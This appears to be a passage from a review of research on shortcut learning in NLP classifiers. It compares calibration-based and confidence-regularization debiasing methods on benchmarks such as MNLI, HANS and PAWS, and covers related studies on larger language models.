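A prediction counted as shortcut-based when its most influential words were also among the 5% of words with the highest scores for the predicted label. By this measure, every model relied on shortcuts for more than half of its predictions on every task.

Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results do not support a general rule that low ECE goes with more shortcuts. The conclusion best fits their results for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where BERT had the highest share of shortcut predictions (67%) and the lowest ECE (0.11), while DeBERTa had 54% and 0.22. But for sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for, BERT had both the highest share (97%) and by far the highest ECE (0.39).

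The results support the weaker claim that ECE cannot detect shortcuts. The share of shortcut predictions was above 90% for all five models, both in sorting news by topic and in detecting hate speech, but ECE was 0.01 for news and 0.36 to 0.48 for hate speech. Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference to the shortcuts mostly giving correct answers for news and wrong ones for hate speech.

Their measure also counts some words that a model ought to use. One of their examples of a shortcut in sentiment classification is "awesome", which does express a positive opinion. They treat such words as more generalizable than punctuation but include both in the total, so the percentages overstate reliance on bias if bias means only cues that a model should ignore.

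### Calibration for each group and across domains

Kina and Petersen describe shortcut learning as a calibration problem. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model separately for each group it can recognize, so its average prediction for a group matches the share of positive cases in that group. On their chest X-rays, a classifier calibrated for patients with and without a drain has to give a patient with a drain a higher probability of disease than an equally ill patient without one.

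On test data where the disease is equally common in patients with and without drains, such a classifier should be overconfident about disease in patients with drains and underconfident about it in those without. Kina and Petersen found this pattern in a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a pre-trained medical image model.

The recalibration divides the predicted odds by the odds of disease in the patient's group, as if half of each group had the disease. Assuming a different share, the same for both groups, would multiply every patient's odds by the same factor and so would not change their ranking.

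In the two-cue example, this division turns the model that uses both cues into the core-only model. When both cues point to entailment, the odds of entailment fall from 36:1 to 9:1, as they did under product of experts with a calibrated bias-only model. When only the core cue points to entailment, the odds rise from 2.25:1 to 9:1. A general reduction in confidence, by contrast, would leave the bias cue's influence on the ranking intact.

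This is how recalibration could bring an ordinary network's AUC to 0.73 whether or not the presence of a drain matched the presence of disease. A calibration curve normally preserves the order of the images within a group, so the change must come from shifting the scores of patients with drains relative to those without.

The correction can also go too far. For a classifier on frozen features from the medical image model MedSigLIP, recalibration lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.76 on images where the drain and the disease were both present or both absent, and raised it from 0.57 to 0.87 on images with only one of them. If the drain no longer had any influence, the two values should have been about equal. The AUC was higher on the second group, so the classifier seems to have begun using the drain as evidence against the disease.

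Kina and Petersen also trained models with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores, calculated separately for diseased and healthy patients. With MedImageInsight, the version that estimates these averages over the whole training set gave AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89, and recalibrating that model moved them further apart, to 0.68 and 0.94. The 100 test images were balanced across the four combinations of drain and disease. The drain labels came from another classifier, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, although Kina and Petersen kept only the images on which it was most certain. Recalibration requires knowing each patient's group, so it could not correct for a bias that nobody has identified.

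**Domains in which the cue varies.** Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use calibration to detect spurious features by measuring it in several domains, such as hospitals. They require that

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p, domain e) = p, for every output p and every training domain e.

If a classifier gives some patients in two hospitals a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital but 95% in the other, the relationship between the evidence it uses and illness probably differs between the hospitals.

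In the two-cue example, suppose the bias cue is right 80% of the time in one domain and 60% in another. When the cues agree, the core cue's label is correct with probability 0.973 in the first domain and 0.931 in the second. When they conflict, the probabilities are 0.692 and 0.857. Because these probabilities differ between domains, a model whose confidence depends on whether the cues agree cannot be calibrated in both. It can be calibrated in both if it ignores the bias cue and always assigns 0.90 to the core cue's label.

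Calibrating a model for each group within one dataset therefore encourages it to use the cue, while calibrating it across domains where the cue's strength varies discourages this. Accuracy must still be required separately, because a model that always outputs 0.5 is also calibrated in both domains when the two labels are equally common.

Wald and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers whose features follow normal distributions within each class. If there are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains differ enough from one another, a classifier calibrated in every domain gives the spurious features zero weight. The proof assumes unlimited data, and the researchers regard it as motivating their methods, not fully justifying them.

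Their experiments suggest the idea is useful beyond that setting. They trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST in three ways and found a correlation of −0.92 between out-of-domain accuracy and average expected calibration error on held-out data from the training domains. They also corrected models for satellite images and tissue slides, either by fitting one calibration curve to the worst training domain or by further training the top layers with a penalty on each domain's calibration error.

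| Test | Ordinary training | Calibration curve | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst new region | 32.6 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tumor detection, new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 75.8 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, averaged over four runs. The tumor detection scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for ordinary training, so the satellite results are more reliable.

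Even given these findings, the ECE results of Utama and colleagues are not evidence of reduced bias. The words that predict the label do so almost equally well in both of their MNLI sets, so a model could rely on those words and still be calibrated on each set. A test like that of Wald and colleagues would need training domains in which the link between overlap or negation and the label varies in strength, and the standard MNLI data do not include such domains.

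### What probes find in debiased models

A model's output can also become less biased while its internal representation holds as much information about the bias as before. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) examined this with probes in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained a linear classifier on the vector that BERT passes to its final classification layer to predict whether the sentence pair had a given bias feature, such as complete word overlap or a negation word in the hypothesis. Half of the pairs had the feature.

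A powerful probe can extract a feature that is hard to find, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. Mendelson and Belinkov also calculated how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. They trained the probe on growing portions of the data, used it each time to encode the next portion, and added up the bits. Their measure is

compression = n log₂ K / L

where n is the number of examples, K is the number of possible answers and L is the number of bits needed. A compression of 1 means that the probe gives no help, and higher values mean that the feature is easier to extract. For word overlap in MNLI, the 18,542 yes-or-no answers would take 18,542 bits without a probe. They took about 5,800 with the representation of ordinary BERT, and about 4,000 after confidence regularization.

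The table gives the results for confidence regularization, averaged over five runs, with challenge-set accuracies in percent. For overlap and unbroken stretches, the challenge sets are the non-entailed pairs from the matching group in HANS. The challenge set for negation is a hard portion of MNLI, and the remaining one is FEVER-Symmetric.

| Training data and bias | Compression, ordinary BERT | Compression, confidence regularization | Challenge set, ordinary BERT | Challenge set, confidence regularization |
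|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, overlap | 3.2 | 4.6 | 38.9 | 53.2 |
| MNLI, unbroken stretch | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| MNLI, negation | 2.42 | 2.85 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| SNLI, overlap | 4.6 | 4.2 | 48.4 | 62.0 |
| SNLI, unbroken stretch | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 14.9 |
| FEVER, negation | 2.97 | 3.03 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

On MNLI, the method made all three biases easier to extract. On SNLI, both overlap features became harder to extract, though the differences were not much larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy on HANS rose in both cases, so what a probe can extract does not determine how the model predicts. On FEVER, both measures stayed almost the same.

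Mendelson and Belinkov used the later version of the method, for unknown biases, rather than the models in *Mind the Trade-off*. In this version, the bias-only model is a BERT trained on a small sample. The bias weights reflect whatever that BERT learned first, which may not be the feature under test. This could explain why accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.6 for Utama and colleagues, who used a claim-only model.

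Other methods gave similar results, and nearly all the debiased models had higher compression than ordinary BERT. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one method by raising its example weights to a higher power, compression rose further. In six of seven comparisons across methods, models that gained more on the challenge set also rose more in compression, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.76. Each comparison covered only six to eight models, so the individual correlations are weak evidence, but the experiment with a single method is consistent with them.

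The effect also seems fairly specific to the biases. For nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, debiased models had only slightly higher compression than ordinary BERT. However, much of the information about the biases does not come from debiasing. Compression for overlap was 1.9 before BERT had any training on MNLI and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurements in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*. On MNLI, confidence regularization raised compression for overlap from 3.29 to 4.34, while reweighting and product of experts each raised it to 3.68. Confidence regularization also had the highest compression of the three methods for unbroken stretches and for negation. On SNLI, it raised compression for overlap from 4.39 to 5.20, the opposite of what Mendelson and Belinkov found. The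 exception for SNLI may therefore have depended on Mendelson and Belinkov's setup.

### Whether bias in the representation matters

Lyu and colleagues conclude that existing methods only adjust how the model maps biased features to labels, instead of replacing those features with better ones. Confidence regularization should somewhat increase what a probe can extract. Two entailments that are equally clear in meaning might have soft labels of 0.53 and 0.89 because the first has complete overlap and a β of 0.8, while the second has a β of 0.3. To reproduce this difference, the main model has to detect the overlap and use it to set its confidence, even if it no longer uses the overlap to choose a label.

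A model can encode a feature without relying on it, and some bias features are useful. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that a model may need information about negation in order to generalize, so making that information easier to extract is not necessarily bad. The negation probe only tests whether a negation word is present, so it would succeed equally well with a model that predicts contradiction from the word "never" and with one that correctly accounts for how "never" changes the sentence's meaning.

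Work on the last layer of a network supports this more favorable interpretation. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrained only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, giving more weight to examples that the network had predicted poorly. On several image and language tasks, this improved on the best published results among methods that do not need labels for the bias cue. The retrained layer received the same representation as before, including all its information about the bias. Similarly, the recalibrated X-ray networks became more accurate on misleading images with no change to their representation.

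Leftover bias matters more if someone later retrains the model. A new output layer fitted to biased data could pick up the overlap cue again, and confidence regularization may have made the cue easier to find. Mendelson and Belinkov are also concerned about social bias, where the information itself may be unwanted even if it doesn't affect the model's predictions. For a fixed model used only to label sentence pairs, leftover bias matters only if it affects the predictions.

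Training can make bias harder to extract from a model's representations. Lyu and colleagues' method trains BERT to give similar representations to examples that share a label but differ in their bias features, and different representations to examples that share bias features but not the label. It lowered compression for overlap on MNLI from 3.29 to 2.79, and they report better out-of-domain results than earlier methods without losing in-domain accuracy. But the probe still identified overlapping pairs with 85% accuracy, compared with 89% for ordinary BERT, so most of the information remained. The lower compression may not have caused the better results, because the method also changed what the model learned about the task.

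*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a feature completely can lower accuracy even in a balanced dataset, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the feature. Removal can also make a model more susceptible to other spurious features. Khani and Liang avoided the loss of overall accuracy with robust self-training, in which a model with the feature helps to train a model without it.

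## Where confidence regularization works and where it fails

Confidence regularization did worst on paraphrase identification. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on QQP with bias weights from the overlap features, then tested it on the Quora pairs in PAWS. Nearly all of these pairs have high word overlap, but most are not paraphrases. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column averages the two PAWS scores. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 in that column.

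| Method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | PAWS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 |

After confidence regularization, BERT still labelled four out of five PAWS non-duplicates as duplicates, and its accuracy on QQP duplicates had fallen by 3.4 points. Product of experts got half of the PAWS non-duplicates right, but mislabelled 29% of the duplicates. Part of that change comes simply from answering "non-duplicate" more often, which the average in the last column discounts. By this measure, product of experts gained 7 points and confidence regularization gained 2.

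Utama and colleagues describe their result as a balance point where accuracy on non-duplicates cannot rise further without lowering accuracy on duplicates. The higher averages of the other two methods suggest that BERT could have learned more from the same data. But none of the methods did well. If the test set has the same share of paraphrases as the whole Quora part of PAWS (31.3%), always answering "non-duplicate" would have been more accurate than any of the four models.

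### Too many biased examples or too few exceptions

Utama and colleagues attribute the in-domain loss to the amount of bias in QQP. Overlap alone correctly labels almost 80% of the training pairs, and the bias-only model's confidence, β, is above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with only 12% in MNLI. Most soft labels in QQP are therefore nearly flat. If the teacher gives a duplicate a probability of 0.98, the soft label is 0.69 when β is 0.8 and 0.55 when β is 0.95. Such labels may give the main model too little signal to reach its best accuracy.

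One experiment varied the amount of bias by adding increasing numbers of PAWS pairs, up to 2,500, to the QQP training data and testing on 10,000 other PAWS pairs. With all 2,500 added, confidence regularization reached 77.05% accuracy, compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT. Product of experts reached 93% on the non-duplicates, but its accuracy on duplicates fell by up to 40%. This was the setting in which confidence regularization worked best.

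The 2,500 additions supplied pairs with high overlap that are not paraphrases. QQP has only about 200 such pairs among those whose two questions consist of exactly the same words. Overlap predicts the wrong label for them, so β is low and the teacher's prediction stays almost unchanged. The repair can't have worked by making the soft labels sharper in general, because QQP has more than 360,000 training pairs and the additions lower the share with a β above 0.8 by less than half a percentage point. Confidence regularization seems to make better use of exceptions to the bias when there are some thousands of them, but it could not make up for their absence. More exceptions may also help more than the method does. Zhang and colleagues reached 85% on PAWS with ordinary training and about 12,000 added pairs, though on a different split of the data.

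This explains the poor result on PAWS, but not the drop in accuracy on QQP itself. Later results from the same researchers cast doubt on whether flat soft labels alone cause that drop.

### Biases that nobody has identified

For their later version, which is meant for unknown biases, Utama and colleagues had to decide how long to train the small-sample BERT that serves as the bias-only model. They tried samples of 500 to 2,000 examples and one to five passes over them, and looked for a model that met two conditions:

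- it labels about 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly
- more than 90% of its predictions have a confidence above 0.9.

For MNLI this took 2,000 examples and three passes, and for QQP 500 examples and four passes. Neither condition requires a challenge set.

The conditions imply that at least half of the MNLI training examples had a β above 0.9, because at least 60% of the predictions were right and fewer than 10% had confidence below 0.9. That is a larger share of flattened soft labels than in QQP, yet accuracy on MNLI fell by only 0.6 points. So a high share of biased examples doesn't have to reduce in-domain accuracy much, and something else about QQP must contribute to the loss there. One possibility is that QQP has only two labels, so its flattened soft labels can't indicate which wrong label is more plausible, as those in MNLI can.

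A bias-only model trained on so little data might rely on a different cue each time it is trained. To check this, Utama and colleagues trained ten of them on different samples of MNLI. Nine reached 61% to 65% accuracy on the development set. They scored 79% to 85% on the pairs that an overlap model gets right and 56% to 59% on the rest. They also scored 72% to 77% on the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right and 48% to 50% on the rest. These nine models had evidently learned both the overlap and hypothesis-only biases, with some consistency. The tenth did no better than guessing, but this failure is easy to notice and to correct by drawing a new sample.

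The table compares the challenge-set scores of confidence regularization when used with each of the two kinds of bias-only model. The HANS and FEVER-Symmetric scores are accuracies. The PAWS scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's pairs that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Hand-built bias-only model | Small-sample BERT | Small-sample BERT, annealed |
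|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.5 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 63.1 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| PAWS duplicates | 48.7 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| PAWS non-duplicates | 17.6 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 28.7 |

Confidence regularization lost very little when the bias was unknown. On FEVER, in-domain accuracy even rose from 85.6% to 87.9%. On PAWS, the method did slightly better with the small-sample model than with the overlap features, but it scored poorly with both. A model that labels every pair a duplicate would have an F1 score of about 48 on duplicates, so all four models are close to doing that. With the same small-sample BERT, example reweighting raised the score on non-duplicates to 69.9 and product of experts raised it to 69.4. On QQP, however, the F1 score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 75.7 with example reweighting and to 77.4 with product of experts. The weak result on PAWS therefore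 comes from confidence regularization and not from the choice of bias-only model.

### Transfer to other inference datasets

A model could improve on a challenge set by learning another shortcut. Utama and colleagues therefore tested their MNLI-trained models, without further tuning, on four other inference datasets. SICK consists mostly of sentences from image and video captions, and SciTail of statements made from science exam questions. RTE combines the first three rounds of an older competition in recognizing entailment, and the GLUE diagnostics are a hand-made collection covering many linguistic phenomena. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary BERT and the change in points under confidence regularization.

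| Bias-only model | SICK | RTE | GLUE diagnostics | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy of ordinary BERT) | 55.2 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Overlap features (change) | +1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Small-sample BERT (change) | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Small-sample BERT, annealed (change) | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Targeting the overlap bias alone lowered accuracy on two of the four datasets, while the small-sample versions raised it on all four, by 1.1 points on average. Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several biases at once generalizes better. This is plausible, but most of the differences are below a point and the spread between runs is unknown, so most of the evidence comes from SICK. The gain of six to eight points on HANS, a test built around overlap, corresponds to about one point on ordinary data from other sources.

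A newer experiment supports the worry about correcting only one bias. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a method that adds corrections one at a time to a model trained on MNLI. The first correction lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%. Accuracy recovered only as more were added, reaching 62.3% with six. The paper compares this to Whac-a-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

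### Results from other research groups

Two groups included confidence regularization in their own comparisons, both using BERT-base and five runs. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, reran the published code for the annealed version, which is meant for unknown biases. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, list confidence regularization among the methods that need prior knowledge of which examples are biased. The table gives accuracy in percent.

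| Test | Honda: ordinary BERT | Honda: confidence regularization | Korakakis: ordinary BERT | Korakakis: confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| HANS | 55.2 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| FEVER | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 58.5 | 59.7 | 55.9 | 62.4 |
| QQP | 91.5 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| PAWS | 36.7 | 31.0 | 33.8 | 52.7 |

Both groups reproduced the original result on MNLI and HANS, finding a gain of 8 to 10 points on HANS, compared with 8 originally, and almost no change on MNLI. On PAWS, however, the method lowered BERT's score by nearly 6 points in one study and raised it by 19 in the other. Scores varied by only one to three points between runs, so chance does not explain the difference.

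The way each group chose its models probably matters more. Honda and colleagues used only in-domain data to select the training epoch and the strength of annealing, since someone facing an unknown bias has no challenge set to tune on. Selecting for in-domain accuracy tends to favor strong annealing, which lets the model rely on the bias again. Honda and colleagues say the annealing constant was originally tuned on challenge sets, but Utama and colleagues report using only training data to set it. The gap between the results of Honda and colleagues and those of Korakakis and colleagues is not limited to confidence regularization. It also appears with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. JTT scored 36.0% on PAWS in the study by Honda and colleagues and 52.5% in the one by Korakakis and colleagues.

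The original PAWS scores lie between the two, closer to the pessimistic one. A robust gain on PAWS therefore seems unlikely without added exceptions or some knowledge of the test. Even on in-domain criteria, confidence regularization had the highest HANS score of the existing methods Honda and colleagues reran, ahead of JTT at 57.3%.

Korakakis and colleagues also used stress tests, which alter ordinary test examples in several ways instead of targeting one bias. Confidence regularization hardly helped on these tests. The score went from 62.9% to 62.5% for MNLI, from 62.8% to 63.9% for FEVER and from 63.5% to 65.3% for QQP. As with the four inference datasets, most of the improvement on HANS did not carry over to broader tests.

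Besides sentence pairs, the same study tested the method on single texts, where the bias is a link between the label and a group or a kind of wording.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary BERT | Confidence regularization | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDCL18 (abusive tweets) | average | 81.3 | 76.3 | 69.5 |
| | minority examples | 35.6 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | average | 85.2 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
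| | minority examples | 63.5 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.4 | 52.9 |

Minority examples are those in which the usual link between feature and label fails. On the tweets, confidence regularization gained 20 points on these examples but lost 5 points on average, a far larger loss than on MNLI. This would be expected if the bias cue carries information that the text does not otherwise provide, or if exceptions are rare, but the study does not test which explanation applies. On the Amazon reviews, where the measure is accuracy for reviewers near the bottom of the range, the method produced no gain. Those reviewers differ from others in many ways, so a method aimed at one cue can do little to improve accuracy for them.

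The method was also among the slower ones to train, taking 7 hours on MNLI, compared with 4 for ordinary BERT and 6 for product of experts.

Some other comparisons only look like replications. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes confidence regularization in its results, but takes the method's MNLI and FEVER scores from Utama and colleagues. Several recent studies leave the method out. *UNMASK* (2026) uses product of experts, which raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8% over three runs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares correction methods for images, also without confidence regularization. It finds that choosing settings becomes unreliable when exceptions to the bias are scarce in the validation data too, which favors methods with few settings.

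### Methods that came after it

Later methods pursue the same aim of robustness without in-domain loss, and most of them do so without flattening the labels of biased examples.

*Interpolation.* Korakakis and colleagues leave the labels alone and change the internal representation. A very small BERT first sorts the training examples into those it gets right, which are probably biased, and those it gets wrong. For each biased example xᵢ, the method then picks an exception xⱼ with the same label and mixes the two:

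zᵢ = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ)

Here f is BERT's representation of the input and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, an entailed pair with full overlap might be mixed with an entailed pair whose sentences share few words. This weakens the overlap signal but keeps the label correct, so the model can learn to base its confidence on better evidence than overlap. In the paper's comparison, this method scored 75.6% on HANS, 68.7% on FEVER-Symmetric and 56.9% on PAWS, with in-domain accuracy within 0.6 points of ordinary BERT on all three tasks. It also beat confidence regularization by 4 to 6 points on every stress test. These results come from the paper that introduced the method, but they suggest that robustness does not require lowering confidence.

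Honda and colleagues give BERT 10 to 15 output layers, called experts, and a router that weights them. A penalty encourages the router to send different inputs to different experts, so that the experts come to depend on different cues. At test time, pessimistic combination can replace the router. It scores each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose three experts give "duplicate" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. Their average is 0.62, which favors "duplicate". But the lowest probability for "duplicate" is 0.05 and the lowest for "non-duplicate" is 0.10, so the pessimistic rule picks "non-duplicate". A single expert that uses word order can therefore change the prediction even when several others rely on word overlap.

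The rule raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.9% to 55.7% and on HANS from 59.4% to 67.2%, without any tuning on challenge sets. It lowered accuracy on QQP from 91.4% to 83.8% and on MNLI from 84.4% to 81.0%. Unlike a debiased model, this one can be used with the router on or off after training, and leaving the router on keeps in-domain accuracy unchanged. But it is hard to know which mode suits a new set of inputs. Honda and colleagues found that the router treated the inputs in HANS and PAWS as much more alike than in-domain ones, which might serve as a warning. On FEVER, however, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

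Li and colleagues train the model to give similar predictions with and without the three words that influence it most. They mask these words more often in examples that a bias-only model labels with confidence. Their model reached 68.6% on HANS and 41.8% on PAWS. It matched ordinary BERT's 84.5% on MNLI and scored 90.7% on QQP, compared with BERT's 91.0%. It was also less confident than an ordinary model, especially on FEVER and PAWS, although it was not directly trained to be. Reducing reliance on a few words can therefore lower confidence, whereas confidence regularization is meant to lower confidence in order to reduce that reliance.

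The closest successor is undecided learning, from Cheng and Amiri's *FairFlow* (2025). They damage an input so that mainly the biased part remains, then train the model to be undecided about the label of the damaged version. Confidence regularization lowers confidence on the intact example, even when its meaning makes the label clear. *FairFlow* penalizes confidence only where the core evidence is missing, so a model can remain fully confident on a clear pair. *FairFlow* reports better results than earlier methods on out-of-domain and hard test examples, without losing in-domain performance. If these results hold up elsewhere, they would favor narrowing the original idea so that a model is unsure when the bias cue is all it has to go on, rather than whenever the cue is present.

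### Larger models and language models

Nearly all the evidence on confidence regularization comes from BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters. Size alone reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Korakakis and colleagues tested larger models with ordinary training, and the best, T5 with 3 billion parameters, scored 78.9% on HANS and 51.2% on PAWS. GPT-2 with 750 million parameters scored 70.8% and 47.5%. Interpolation raised both models' scores by 5 to 7 points on HANS and 12 to 14 on PAWS, so debiasing still helped. Some newer models do much better on HANS. Two that Delaunay tested in 2026, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, scored above 93%.

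Models that answer from a prompt, without training on MNLI or QQP, have had less opportunity to learn those datasets' quirks, but they can still rely on superficial cues. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that larger language models were more likely to use shortcuts when prompted with no examples or only a few. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to do worse on inferences involving metaphor when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words. Those sentences also tended to be longer, so overlap may be only part of the reason.

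*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examines why language models keep much more of their accuracy on corrupted MNLI pairs than on corrupted pairs from ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to mislead models. The models might remember MNLI from their training text, or the corrupted pairs might still contain cues to the label. To test for memory, the researchers hid one word per example and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. In the sentence-pair tasks, it restored 43% to 70% of the words exactly, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the example, the rate dropped to 23% to 35%. A search of the training text of OLMo, whose training data are public, also found many of the source passages behind ANLI but few of the actual test items. Memory therefore seems not to fully explain the results, and surviving cues may also play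 a part.

None of these studies includes HANS or PAWS scores for the leading chat models of 2026, so the extent to which word overlap still misleads them is an open question.

After pre-training, companies train language models further on example responses, which can also contain biases. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, the pattern was that good answers to questions about a document contained a date. In another, it was that correct answers to arithmetic problems lay between 1 and 5. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good responses; DPO, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse response; and KTO, which needs only a mark of good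 or bad for each response. Across nine datasets and both bias levels, this produced 162 trained models.

Accuracy often fell as more of the training data contained the pattern, but not always. The clearest drop came when the preferred response to every affected question was "no answer". In arithmetic, accuracy mostly stayed level or rose slightly as the share of affected data went from 10% to 90%, and DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning. On most of the document questions, supervised fine-tuning did better, scoring about 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that imitating whole answers teaches a model to use the document, while comparing answers draws attention to whatever sets the good ones apart, such as a date. They did not train on data free of the pattern, so they measured the effect of adding more of it but not the effect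 of having any.

Neither they nor the other studies of language models discussed here tried a penalty on confidence. For models that write free text, it is unclear what such a penalty should act on. Flattening the probabilities of the next word would make the wording more varied, but the method requires uncertainty about whether the answer is right. A language model with a classification layer would avoid this difficulty. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses such a model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. Confidence regularization could be applied to it unchanged, though the large model would have to be trained twice.
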